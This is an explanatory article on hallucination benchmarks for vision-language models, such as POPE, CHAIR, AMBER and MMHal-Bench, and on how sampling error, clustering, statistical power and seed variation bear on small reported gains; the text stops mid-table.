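# How reliable are small improvements on hallucination and faithfulness benchmarks?

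## How hallucination and faithfulness are scored

In AI research, a hallucination is output that the image, source text or facts do not support. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a written prompt and produces text, hallucinates when it mentions a bench in a photograph without one. A language model hallucinates when its summary of a report gives a figure that is not in the report. Faithfulness is the degree to which the image or source text supports the output.

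Researchers have proposed many mitigation methods, which aim to reduce hallucination by changing a model's training, decoding or internal activations. They usually report the result as a change in a few benchmark scores, often of only a point or two. How much a one-point change matters depends on what the benchmark counts.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of hallucination: text that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, or with established knowledge. The image benchmarks below measure the first kind, mostly by checking whether a named object is in the picture. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates captions that name wrong or definitely absent objects ("intrinsic" hallucination) from captions that name objects whose presence can't be determined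 from the image ("extrinsic"). A scorer with only the labels "present" and "absent" has to choose one even when the image doesn't show which is correct.

### How a model picks its words

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (Fieback, Balar and colleagues, 2025) writes this probability as p(y_t | v, q, y_<t), where y_t is the next token, v is the image, q is the prompt and y_<t is the tokens so far. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeating a run should give the same text. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs of one model on the same image can give different captions. Some papers use beam search, which keeps several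 candidate texts in parallel and outputs the most probable one.

The decoding rule affects how much improvement a mitigation method can show. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, define mitigation as moving probability from a hallucinated token h to a correct token c until p(c) > p(h). Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when p(c) overtakes p(h). If there are only two candidate tokens and the hallucinated one has 70% of the probability, lowering it to 51% leaves the caption unchanged, while lowering it from 51% to 49% removes the error. Under sampling, both changes would reduce hallucinations, on average, in proportion to their size.

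### POPE

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions instead of free description. It builds on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects of 80 classes.

1. Draw 500 images at random from the COCO validation set, each with more than three annotated objects.
2. For each image, take three objects that the annotations list and ask "Is there a dog in the image?" (or whatever the object is). The right answer is "yes".
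3. Take three objects that the annotations do not list and ask the same question. The right answer is "no".
4. Search the model's reply for "yes" or "no" and compare it with the label.

The benchmark has three splits, each with its own rule for choosing absent objects. The random split uses any objects absent from the image. The popular split uses the three most frequent objects in the dataset that the image lacks. The adversarial split uses the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the image, such as a keyboard when the image shows a laptop and a mouse. Adversarial questions are usually the hardest, because models tend to hallucinate objects that commonly appear together.

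Each split has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, point out that the three splits share the same images and the same "yes" questions, and differ only in the "no" questions. The splits are therefore not independent tests, and together they contain at most 6,000 distinct questions, not 9,000. Some papers use a larger version that adds two image datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a nominal total of 27,000 questions.

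Scoring starts from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about a present object and a false positive (FP) a "yes" about an absent one. A true negative (TN) is a "no" about an absent object and a false negative (FN) a "no" about a present one. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all questions
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
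- yes rate = (TP + FP) / all questions

Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score. Neuhaus and Hein report that on the adversarial split, the model Ovis2-8B had 1,290 true positives, 132 false positives, 1,368 true negatives and 210 false negatives. This gives an accuracy of 88.6% (2,658 / 3,000), precision of 90.7%, recall of 86.0%, F1 of 88.3% and a yes rate of 47.4%. On the random split, the true positives and false negatives stay the same because the questions whose correct answer is yes are identical, but the model has only 22 false positives, which raises F1 to 91.7%.

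F1 counts both false positives, which are hallucinations, and false negatives, which are objects the model missed, so it can rise while the number of hallucinations stays the same. If Ovis2-8B correctly said "yes" to 30 of the objects it now misses, and nothing else changed, its adversarial F1 would rise from 88.3% to 89.4%. The same 30 answers would also add about 1.1 points on the random and popular splits, so a results table would show the same improvement three times.

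A model can also get a high F1 by always answering "yes". Li and colleagues found that one early model, MultiModal-GPT, did this on every popular and adversarial question. Its accuracy was 50%, but its F1 was 66.7%. All of these figures depend on the COCO labels being correct, and Neuhaus and Hein found by relabelling the images that some of the labels are wrong.

### CHAIR

CHAIR is older and scores free-form captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues designed it for COCO's 80 object classes in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The scorer splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and maps words to classes with a synonym list, so "player" becomes "person". It handles compounds separately, so "hot dog" does not also count as a dog.

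The scorer then compares these objects with a reference set for the image, which combines the objects that annotators outlined with those that people mentioned in captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high. The outlines leave out some objects that people name. For example, COCO has a class for dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which are not outlined. Captions often omit objects that are plainly visible.

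Two scores follow:

- CHAIR-I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." It mentions three objects from the list (a person, a cell phone and a bench), but the image has no bench. Its CHAIR-I is therefore 1/3, and the caption counts as a full 1 towards CHAIR-S. A second model's caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scores 0 on both.

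A third number, coverage (or object recall), is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Both captions name the woman and the phone, so their coverage is the same and the drop in CHAIR is a real improvement. Without the coverage figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the caption had improved or had simply named fewer objects.

CHAIR only detects invented objects that belong to its 80 classes, so it misses an invented lamp, which is not one of them. It also misses errors in colour, count or position. CHAIR-S scores a long description with one invented object the same as one with five.

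Current papers apply the metric to much longer text than Rohrbach and colleagues did. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random COCO validation images, greedy decoding or beam search, and a limit of 512 new tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." In 2018, the share of captions with a hallucinated object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% on the standard test set. It is now around 50% for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, partly because longer descriptions leave more room for error.

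### AMBER, MMHal-Bench and text benchmarks

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 new images, annotated more fully than those in COCO. Its captioning half gives models the prompt "Describe this image." and computes four scores. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, computed per response and then averaged, whereas CHAIR-I pools all mentions first. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions. Hal is the share of responses with any hallucinated object. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of objects people would expect in the scene but that are absent from it.

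Reporting hallucination alongside coverage makes trade-offs visible. In the original results, GPT-4V had a CHAIR of 4.6 and a Cover of 67.1, against 5.5 and 49.4 for Qwen-VL, meaning that GPT-4V named more of the objects present and a smaller share of the objects it named were wrong. But a larger share of its responses contained a hallucination (a Hal of 30.7 against 23.6), so the models' ranking on hallucination depends on whether one counts objects or responses.

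AMBER's other half consists of yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. Its F1 differs from POPE's because Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall for the questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that says "yes" to nearly everything gets an F1 near 67 on POPE but a very low F1 on AMBER (mPLUG-Owl scored 18.9). The combined AMBER Score is ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1). Not all papers run both halves; *Attention Reallocation* (2025) runs only the captioning half.

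Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench, which uses a judge model, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers. The benchmark has 96 open-ended questions, each about one image, in eight types such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. They picked questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. The original judge, GPT-4, could not take images through its public interface at the time, so it rated each response from 0 to 6 using the question, a human-written answer and the names of the object categories in the image.

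Papers report the average rating and a hallucination rate, which *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) defines as the share of answers rated below 3. With 96 questions, one answer changes the hallucination rate by just over one percentage point. Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments 94% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, though *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) found disagreement in about 20% of the cases checked. Sun and colleagues also warned that short or evasive answers can score well. *SHIELD* (2025) rescored its baseline with a newer GPT-4 because OpenAI had deprecated the original version, so MMHal-Bench scores from 2023 and 2025 may not be comparable.

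Text benchmarks work much like image benchmarks, but with a document in place of the image. The model summarises the document or answers a question from it. A person, a trained classifier or a judge model checks the output against the document, and the score is usually the share of outputs, or of individual statements, that the document supports. A true statement counts as an error if the document does not support it, because the benchmark tests faithfulness to the source.

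### What a typical claim looks like

The following figures come from three recent papers. The "before" column gives results for the unmodified model, and the "after" column gives results for the same model with the paper's method. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, 2026) strengthen selected attention heads, which control how much weight the model gives to each part of the image. Jeong and colleagues lower the scores of candidate words that have unusually weak support in the model's internal image representation.

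| Source | Model | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE accuracy | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE F1 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | POPE accuracy | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| *SHIELD* | Qwen2-VL-7B | POPE accuracy, adversarial | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| *SHIELD* | Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE accuracy, adversarial | 86.2 | 87.4 |
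| Jeong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER Hal (lower is better) | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| Jeong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER Cover | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Jeong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 51.0 | 49.0 |

The main results tables give each of these as a single number with no error bars. On one POPE split, a percentage point of accuracy is 30 answers out of 3,000. The MMHal-Bench gain is a drop from 49 hallucinated answers to 47. The margin over rival methods is often even smaller. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier method already had a POPE accuracy of 85.9 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.3 points below the new method.

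Some papers claim larger gains. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues cut CHAIR-S from 48.2 to 18.2, and Jeong and colleagues cut it from 52.6 to 44.8. Caption scores change much more than POPE scores and need a separate assessment.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a wider comparison, in which unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has a POPE F1 of 85.9. Of the nine earlier methods with a POPE figure, three score higher, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and six score lower. The paper's own method also scores slightly below the baseline on POPE, although it does far better on CHAIR.

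Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same unmodified model. LLaVA-1.5-7B has an AMBER CHAIR of 7.8 in Lu and colleagues' table and 3.7 in Jeong and colleagues' table, while its F1 on the AMBER questions is nearly identical in both (74.7 and 74.8). The captioning set-ups probably differ, perhaps in the permitted caption length. The gap of about four points is several times the 0.7-point improvement in CHAIR that Jeong and colleagues report.

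The "7B" in these names stands for seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and LLaVA-1.5 is about three years old. Researchers still use it for practical reasons. Many methods need access to a model's internal states, which companies do not offer for their closed models; Jeong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Lu and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them to models of about this size, and even then one round of training took almost nine hours on eight GPUs. They also call LLaVA-1.5-7B "a widely used baseline", which leads to further use because a new method needs to be tested on the same model as the methods it is compared with.

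Older models hallucinate more, so a method has more hallucination to remove. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated on 49 before any intervention and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 15. With their method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still hallucinated on 15.

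## Sampling error: how small a gain a benchmark can detect

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jeong and colleagues' method cut hallucinated MMHal-Bench answers from 49 to 47 out of 96. Another 96 questions of the same kind might have given a drop of six or a rise of three. This uncertainty is called sampling error, and it arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained.

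Sampling error remains even if every run gives identical answers. Under greedy decoding, the gain on a fixed set of questions is known exactly, but the gain on other questions is still uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and estimates the average score over that population. For POPE, the population is at best COCO photographs with more than three annotated objects, so even a small error bar on POPE doesn't apply to X-rays or screenshots.

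### The error on a single score

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The variance of one score is then p(1 − p). If the n questions are independent, the variance of their average is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the population value. For an accuracy of 87.1% on one POPE split of 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.61 points, so the 95% interval extends 1.2 points either way. The interval extends 4.4 points either way for a CHAIR-S near 50% on 500 captions, and 10 points for a hallucination rate near 50% on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench.

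F1 needs a different formula because it is a ratio of counts and not an average over questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a large-sample approximation:

SE(F1) = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

This gives Ovis2-8B's F1 of 88.3% on the adversarial split a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points, about the same as the interval for accuracy.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

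Mitigation papers normally compare two methods on the same questions. This reduces the sampling error in the difference between their scores, because a question that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, and its difficulty cancels in the subtraction.

For each question, let D be +1 if only the new method is correct, −1 if only the old method is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. The average of D is the gain, δ. D² equals 1 on every question whose correctness changed and 0 elsewhere, so the average of D² is d, the share of questions that changed. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which here is d − δ². The standard error of the gain is therefore:

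SE(δ) = √((d − δ²)/n)

The two accuracies alone do not determine d. A gain of 45 correct answers could come from 45 corrections and no new errors, or from 500 corrections and 455 new errors. The standard error is far larger in the second case, but results tables rarely show which case applies.

McNemar's test uses the same information. It ignores questions that both methods get right or both get wrong, and counts the b questions that only the new method gets right and the c that only the old method gets right. If neither method is better, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to fall in either group. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes for comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, calculates the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c. When b + c is large, the test can instead use the approximation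 (b − c)/√(b + c), which is significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts a model's token scores for a degraded image from its scores for the real image. On POPE's random COCO split, the method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6%, or from 2,613 correct answers to 2,658.

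If the two scores came from separate sets of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.84 points and the 1.5-point gain would not be significant (p ≈ 0.075). If they came from the same 3,000 questions, and 10% of the answers changed from wrong to right or right to wrong, the standard error would be 0.58 points and the 95% interval for the gain would run from 0.4 to 2.6 points. McNemar's test, which compares the 173 corrected answers with the 128 new errors, would give z = 45/√301 = 2.6 (p ≈ 0.01).

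The 10% is an assumption, but the gain stays significant unless more than about 17% of the answers changed. The yes rate rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, so at least 7.2% of the answers changed, and switching a yes-or-no answer always changes whether it is correct. At 7.2%, the gain would be even more clearly significant.

So the accuracy gain probably isn't an accident of which questions POPE contains, but hallucinations increased. Half the questions concern present objects and half absent ones, so the numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" answers can be calculated from the accuracy and yes rate. Correct "yes" answers rose from about 1,145 to 1,275, and false ones, which are the hallucinations, rose from about 32 to 117. A significance test on accuracy cannot detect this increase because accuracy, like F1, combines hallucinated objects with missed ones.

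Some other margins look weak by the same formula. Chen and colleagues' 0.3-point lead over the best earlier method is a difference of nine answers on one split of 3,000 questions. It would be significant only if there were no more than about 21 questions that one method got right and the other got wrong.

Caption scores need larger gains. A two-point drop in CHAIR-S on 500 captions is a net change of ten captions. It is significant only if no more than about 26 captions switched between having a hallucination and having none, which seems unlikely for a method that rewrites long descriptions. The largest published drops are big enough to be significant. On 500 captions, the drop from 52.6 to 44.8 reported by Jeong and colleagues would be about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing, and the drop from 48.2 to 18.2 reported by Chen and colleagues would be more than ten.

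### Questions that share an image

These formulas all assume that questions are independent, but POPE has six questions about each image. If an image is dark or cluttered, a method may help or hurt on several of its questions at once.

The usual correction is the design effect. If m questions on one image each have variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is mv + m(m − 1)ρv. The design effect is the ratio of this variance to the variance for independent questions, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the standard error grows by its square root. The standard error is unchanged when ρ = 0, while six questions with ρ = 1 provide only as much information as one.

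For a comparison of two methods, ρ has to be the correlation between the paired differences, D, not between the raw scores. POPE papers do not usually report this correlation, though anyone with the item-level answers could compute it in minutes. In the example above, with 10% of answers changing, the 1.5-point gain remains significant as long as ρ is below about 0.15. The correlation might even be negative, because a method that makes the model more likely to say "yes" about an image tends to gain on the three present objects and lose on the three absent ones.

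The correlation varies a great deal across other benchmarks. Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three text benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of exam questions on reading passages, and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading test. On MGSM, which poses each mathematics problem in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

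Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using fewer templates by drawing many versions of a test from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. For a test of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten, with ten problems each. The simple design-effect formula underestimated the increase by 13% to 21%, mainly because Qiu drew the templates without replacement from a small pool, which the formula does not account for. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tasks from the same repository were much less alike (ρ of about 0.04) than GSM-Symbolic problems from the same template.

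Pooling POPE's three splits adds a further problem. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), for example, keeps all 9,000 questions as separate records. But the splits share their 1,500 "yes" questions, as Neuhaus and Hein pointed out, so the pooled accuracy is half the average over those 1,500 plus half the average over at most 4,500 "no" questions. If each question has variance v, the variance of that score is:

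¼ × (v/1,500 + v/4,500) = v/4,500

The pooled set is therefore equivalent to at most 4,500 independent questions. Using n = 9,000 gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.41. This factor doesn't account for shared images, and the pooled set still has only 500 images, now with 18 questions each.

A cluster bootstrap handles both problems without an estimate of ρ:

1. Draw 500 images at random from the benchmark's 500, with replacement, so that some images appear twice or more and others not at all.
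2. For each draw of an image, include all of its questions or captions, with the answers of both methods.
3. Compute the full score for each method on this new set, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

*SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, follows this procedure with 5,000 resamples. It also warns that the paired bootstrap in SciPy, a common Python library, does not identify which captions belong to which image, so the researcher has to supply the grouping. McNemar's test also ignores grouping. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) notes that in robot trials with three repeats of each scene, the test treats the repeats as independent, which can make its p-values too small. The paper relies on bootstrap intervals over whole scenes instead.

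CHAIR-I needs the bootstrap even though each image has only one caption, because both its numerator and its denominator depend on which images are sampled. If one caption has one wrong object out of two and another has one wrong out of ten, CHAIR-I is 2/12, or 17%, whereas the average of the two captions' rates is 30%. Captions that mention more objects count for more, and errors within a caption may be related, so it would be wrong to use the standard error formula for a proportion with the number of mentions as the sample size. The bootstrap accounts for both by resampling whole images and recomputing the ratio each time.

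Some hallucination papers use this method. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, resample image IDs for their CHAIR comparisons and count a change as reliable only if the resulting interval excludes zero. Their largest runs use only 200 resamples, so the interval's endpoints are imprecise, with about five resamples beyond each. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) instead reports the standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds. If all five runs use the same 500 images, that figure measures variation between runs, not sampling error.

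The bootstrap also cannot reliably estimate how much images differ from one another if there are only a few of them. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one. With 500 images, POPE and CHAIR easily avoid this problem.

### How many items a one-point gain needs

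A significance test limits false alarms. Power is the chance of finding a gain that is real, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. To reach it at the 5% significance level, the true gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Substituting the paired standard error and solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ² ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a one-point gain on POPE requires about 7,800 independent questions if 10% of answers change, or about 3,900 if 5% change. One split has 3,000 questions, which is enough only if fewer than about 3.8% of answers change. With a within-image correlation of 0.1, the 7,800 rises to about 11,800 questions, or nearly 2,000 images.

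The table applies the formula to four scores. The shares of changed items are assumed, because papers rarely publish them, and the last two columns don't adjust for clustering.

| Score | Items | 95% interval for one score | Assumed share of items that change | Smallest gain with 80% power | Items needed for a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, one split | 3,000 | ±1.2 | 10% | 1.6 | 7,800 |
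| AMBER Hal, near 19% | 1,004 | ±2.4 | 20% | 3.9 | 15,700 |
| CHAIR-S, near 50% | 500 | ±4.4 | 20% | 5.6 | 15,700 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, near 50% | 96 | ±10.0 | 20% | 12.3 | 15,700 |

Gains below these thresholds can still be significant. Jeong and colleagues' 2.6-point improvement in AMBER Hal would be significant if fewer than about 18% of the responses changed status. But whether a study with low power detects a small gain depends on chance. If a method truly adds one point on a POPE split and 10% of answers change, a significance test will detect the gain about 41% of the time. Every significant result will show a gain of at least 1.1 points, so these results overstate the true gain on average.

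Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found this kind of instability in a related field when comparing ways to choose which eight frames of a long video a model sees before answering a question. On the full set of 900 questions, the best version of Lin's own method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +4.1. On the first 200 questions, three of four comparisons gave effects up to 3.8 times as large as on the full set, and one had the opposite sign. Among 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, 35.8% reversed the sign of the full-set effect. Lin estimated that the smallest detectable gain with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, which by the formula above means that roughly 18% to 29% of answers changed correctness. This gives some support to the 20% in the table, though choosing video frames is a different task from reducing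 hallucination.

Even thousands of questions can be too few. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to detect gaps of the size they display with 80% power. The Open LLM Leaderboard had too few for 11 of 40 pairs of models. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, had too few for 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours among its top ten models, and for 6 of the 9 after a correction for questions on the same subject. The 1.5-point POPE gain also fails the stricter standard of 80% power, since detecting it at d = 10% would take about 3,500 independent questions.

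Kotawala also found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 compared with an unpaired formula. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is already for paired questions.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition on detecting hallucinations in vision-language models. The organisers resampled the results 25,000 times and found that the order of neighbouring systems was often not robust.

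### Miller's recommendations and the problem of small benchmarks

Miller makes five recommendations: report a standard error with every score, use clustered standard errors if questions come in groups, reduce variance where possible, compare models by their differences on each question, and calculate in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller also suggests printing the number of questions and clusters beside each score and, for each comparison, reporting the difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In Miller's example of the sample-size formula, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many.

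When a model samples its answers, averaging several answers to each question removes part of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the answer is a single word, a researcher can reduce the noise further by scoring the probability the model gives to the correct word. On POPE, this score would also reflect shifts in probability too small to change the greedy answer. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens) just to make the score more stable, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

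Bowyer and colleagues accept that benchmarks need error bars but object to the standard way of computing them. The formula p ± 1.96 × SE relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can be poor when there are few questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the model could never make a mistake. If the score is just below 100%, the interval can extend above 100%.

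They simulated benchmarks by drawing 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generating 200 datasets for each one at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed about one time in 13 instead of one in 20. It missed more often on smaller datasets. Resampling with the ordinary bootstrap also produced intervals that missed too often. The same pattern appeared for clustered questions, comparisons of two models and F1.

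For a single accuracy, they recommend either of two intervals. The standard Wilson interval moves the centre from the measured accuracy towards 50% and cannot extend past 0% or 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely; after S correct answers out of N, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. Both had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, and each takes a line or two of code. For clustered or paired questions, they recommend Bayesian models that explicitly represent the clusters or the correlation. For F1, they recommend a similar model of the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

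The choice of formula makes only a modest practical difference on current hallucination benchmarks. POPE has thousands of questions, so Miller's formulas should work well there once they allow for shared images. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, but the standard formula works best when the hallucination rate is near 50%. For 49 hallucinated answers, it gives an interval of 41.0% to 61.0%, and Wilson's formula gives 41.2% to 60.8%. The intervals differ more as models improve and the rate falls. For the 15 hallucinated answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard interval is 8.4% to 22.9% and Wilson's is 9.7% to 24.2%.

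Ninety-six questions are too few to detect a two-point gain, whichever confidence interval is used. Jeong and colleagues' result on LLaVA-1.5-7B would be strongest if the method corrected two answers and introduced no new errors, but even then the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.5. Significance would require at least six corrections with no new errors, a gain of just over six points, and correcting for tests of several methods and benchmarks would raise that requirement.

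## Variation between runs, seeds and prompt wordings

More test questions reduce sampling error, but they do not reduce every kind of uncertainty. A hallucination score also depends on four choices that could have gone differently:

- **Evaluation seed:** this determines which tokens a model draws when it samples its answers.
- **Training seed:** this sets the starting values of newly trained weights and the order of the training examples. It matters only for methods that train something.
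- **Images:** papers that report CHAIR usually draw their own 500 COCO images, so two papers may score the same model on different pictures.
- **Prompt wording:** "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image." ask for the same thing, but a model may respond to them differently.

Whether variation between runs, seeds or prompt wordings counts as noise depends on the claim. If the claim is that a training method reduces hallucination, the training seed matters because other researchers will train with other seeds. It is irrelevant to whether one downloadable model hallucinates less than another, since both models' weights are fixed.

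### Why greedy decoding hides sampling error

Suppose a model samples its answers and gets question i right with probability p_i. If its average accuracy is p and the n questions are independent, the variance of its score in one run has two parts:

p(1 − p)/n = [variance of p_i between questions]/n + [average of p_i(1 − p_i)]/n

A benchmark score varies with the choice of questions and with the random sampling of answers. Rerunning the same questions with new seeds shows only the variation from sampling.

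Suppose a model always gets 2,400 of 3,000 questions right and gets each of the other 600 right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.41 points. A model with the same accuracy under greedy decoding has no variation between runs, because it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The standard error for a new set of questions is 0.55 points for both models.

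A standard error computed from the answers in a single run therefore already includes evaluation-seed noise, so adding seed noise separately would count it twice. The formula also implies that, on a POPE split with an accuracy of 87.1%, the standard deviation between evaluation seeds cannot exceed 0.61 points if the model draws its answers independently.

Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) measured variation between runs on *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark built mainly around footage from fixed cameras, by running Qwen3-VL-8B three times with greedy decoding and different seeds. They separately resampled the test items 10,000 times to measure how much the score depends on the choice of items.

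| Task | Items | Standard deviation over three seeds | 95% interval from resampling items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video question answering | 1,195 | 0.09 | ±2.7 |
| Pointing to objects | 1,005 | 0.42 | ±2.9 |
| Event verification | 163 | 0.31 | ±7.6 |
| Video captioning | 104 | 0.32 | ±2.3 |
| Object tracking | 200 | 0.40 | ±2.9 |

When the intervals are converted to standard errors, sampling error is between 3.6 and 15 times the variation between seeds. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the seed results are "not a basis for judging whether two models differ". The small differences between greedy runs probably come from rounding in parallel GPU calculations, which can change which token is picked when two have almost equal probabilities.

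### Repeated runs on hallucination tests

Fieback and colleagues ran one of their tests, MME, five times with sampled answers. MME has 14 subtasks with pairs of yes-or-no questions, and each subtask has a maximum score of 200. The ± figures in their results are standard deviations over the five runs, not confidence intervals.

On the ten perception subtasks, Fieback and colleagues' method averaged 1,400.3 ± 13.9 over five runs with LLaVA-1.5, against 1,288.6 ± 33.4 for visual contrastive decoding. The standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so evaluation seeds can't explain the gap of 112. On the four cognition subtasks, the averages were 346.3 ± 19.2 and 338.9 ± 16.9, and the gap of 7.4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 11. Neither standard error includes variation from the choice of questions. Fieback and colleagues give no spread for their main POPE and CHAIR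 results, although these also use sampled answers.

The decoding rule changed POPE scores more than a new seed could. On the popular COCO split, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 82.5% when it sampled from all tokens, and the method added 3.7 points. When it sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, its accuracy was 83.5% and the method added 3.5 points. Under greedy decoding, its accuracy was 87.7% and the method lowered it by 0.1 points. Averaging over more seeds would not have revealed that the gain depended on the decoding rule, because sampling lowered the baseline's expected score as well as adding noise.

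Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LOOKBACK*, repeated a CHAIR test with three seeds. Their method, LookBack, has a model write several captions for an image and picks one based on the probability of each token and how much attention the model paid to the image while writing it. They score the chosen caption with an F1 that combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. Higher F1 scores are better, and they are not comparable with CHAIR-S or CHAIR-I scores.

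With five captions per image from LLaVA-1.5-7B, LookBack scored 74.03 in the original run and the best rival 72.76. Over three seeds, LookBack averaged 76.38 ± 2.03 and the best rival, a method called VAUQ that masks parts of the image to estimate uncertainty, averaged 75.91 ± 2.98. Subtracting the original run from the three-run totals gives the average of the two added runs:

| How the caption was chosen | Original run | Average of the two added runs |
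|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.2 | 76.6 |
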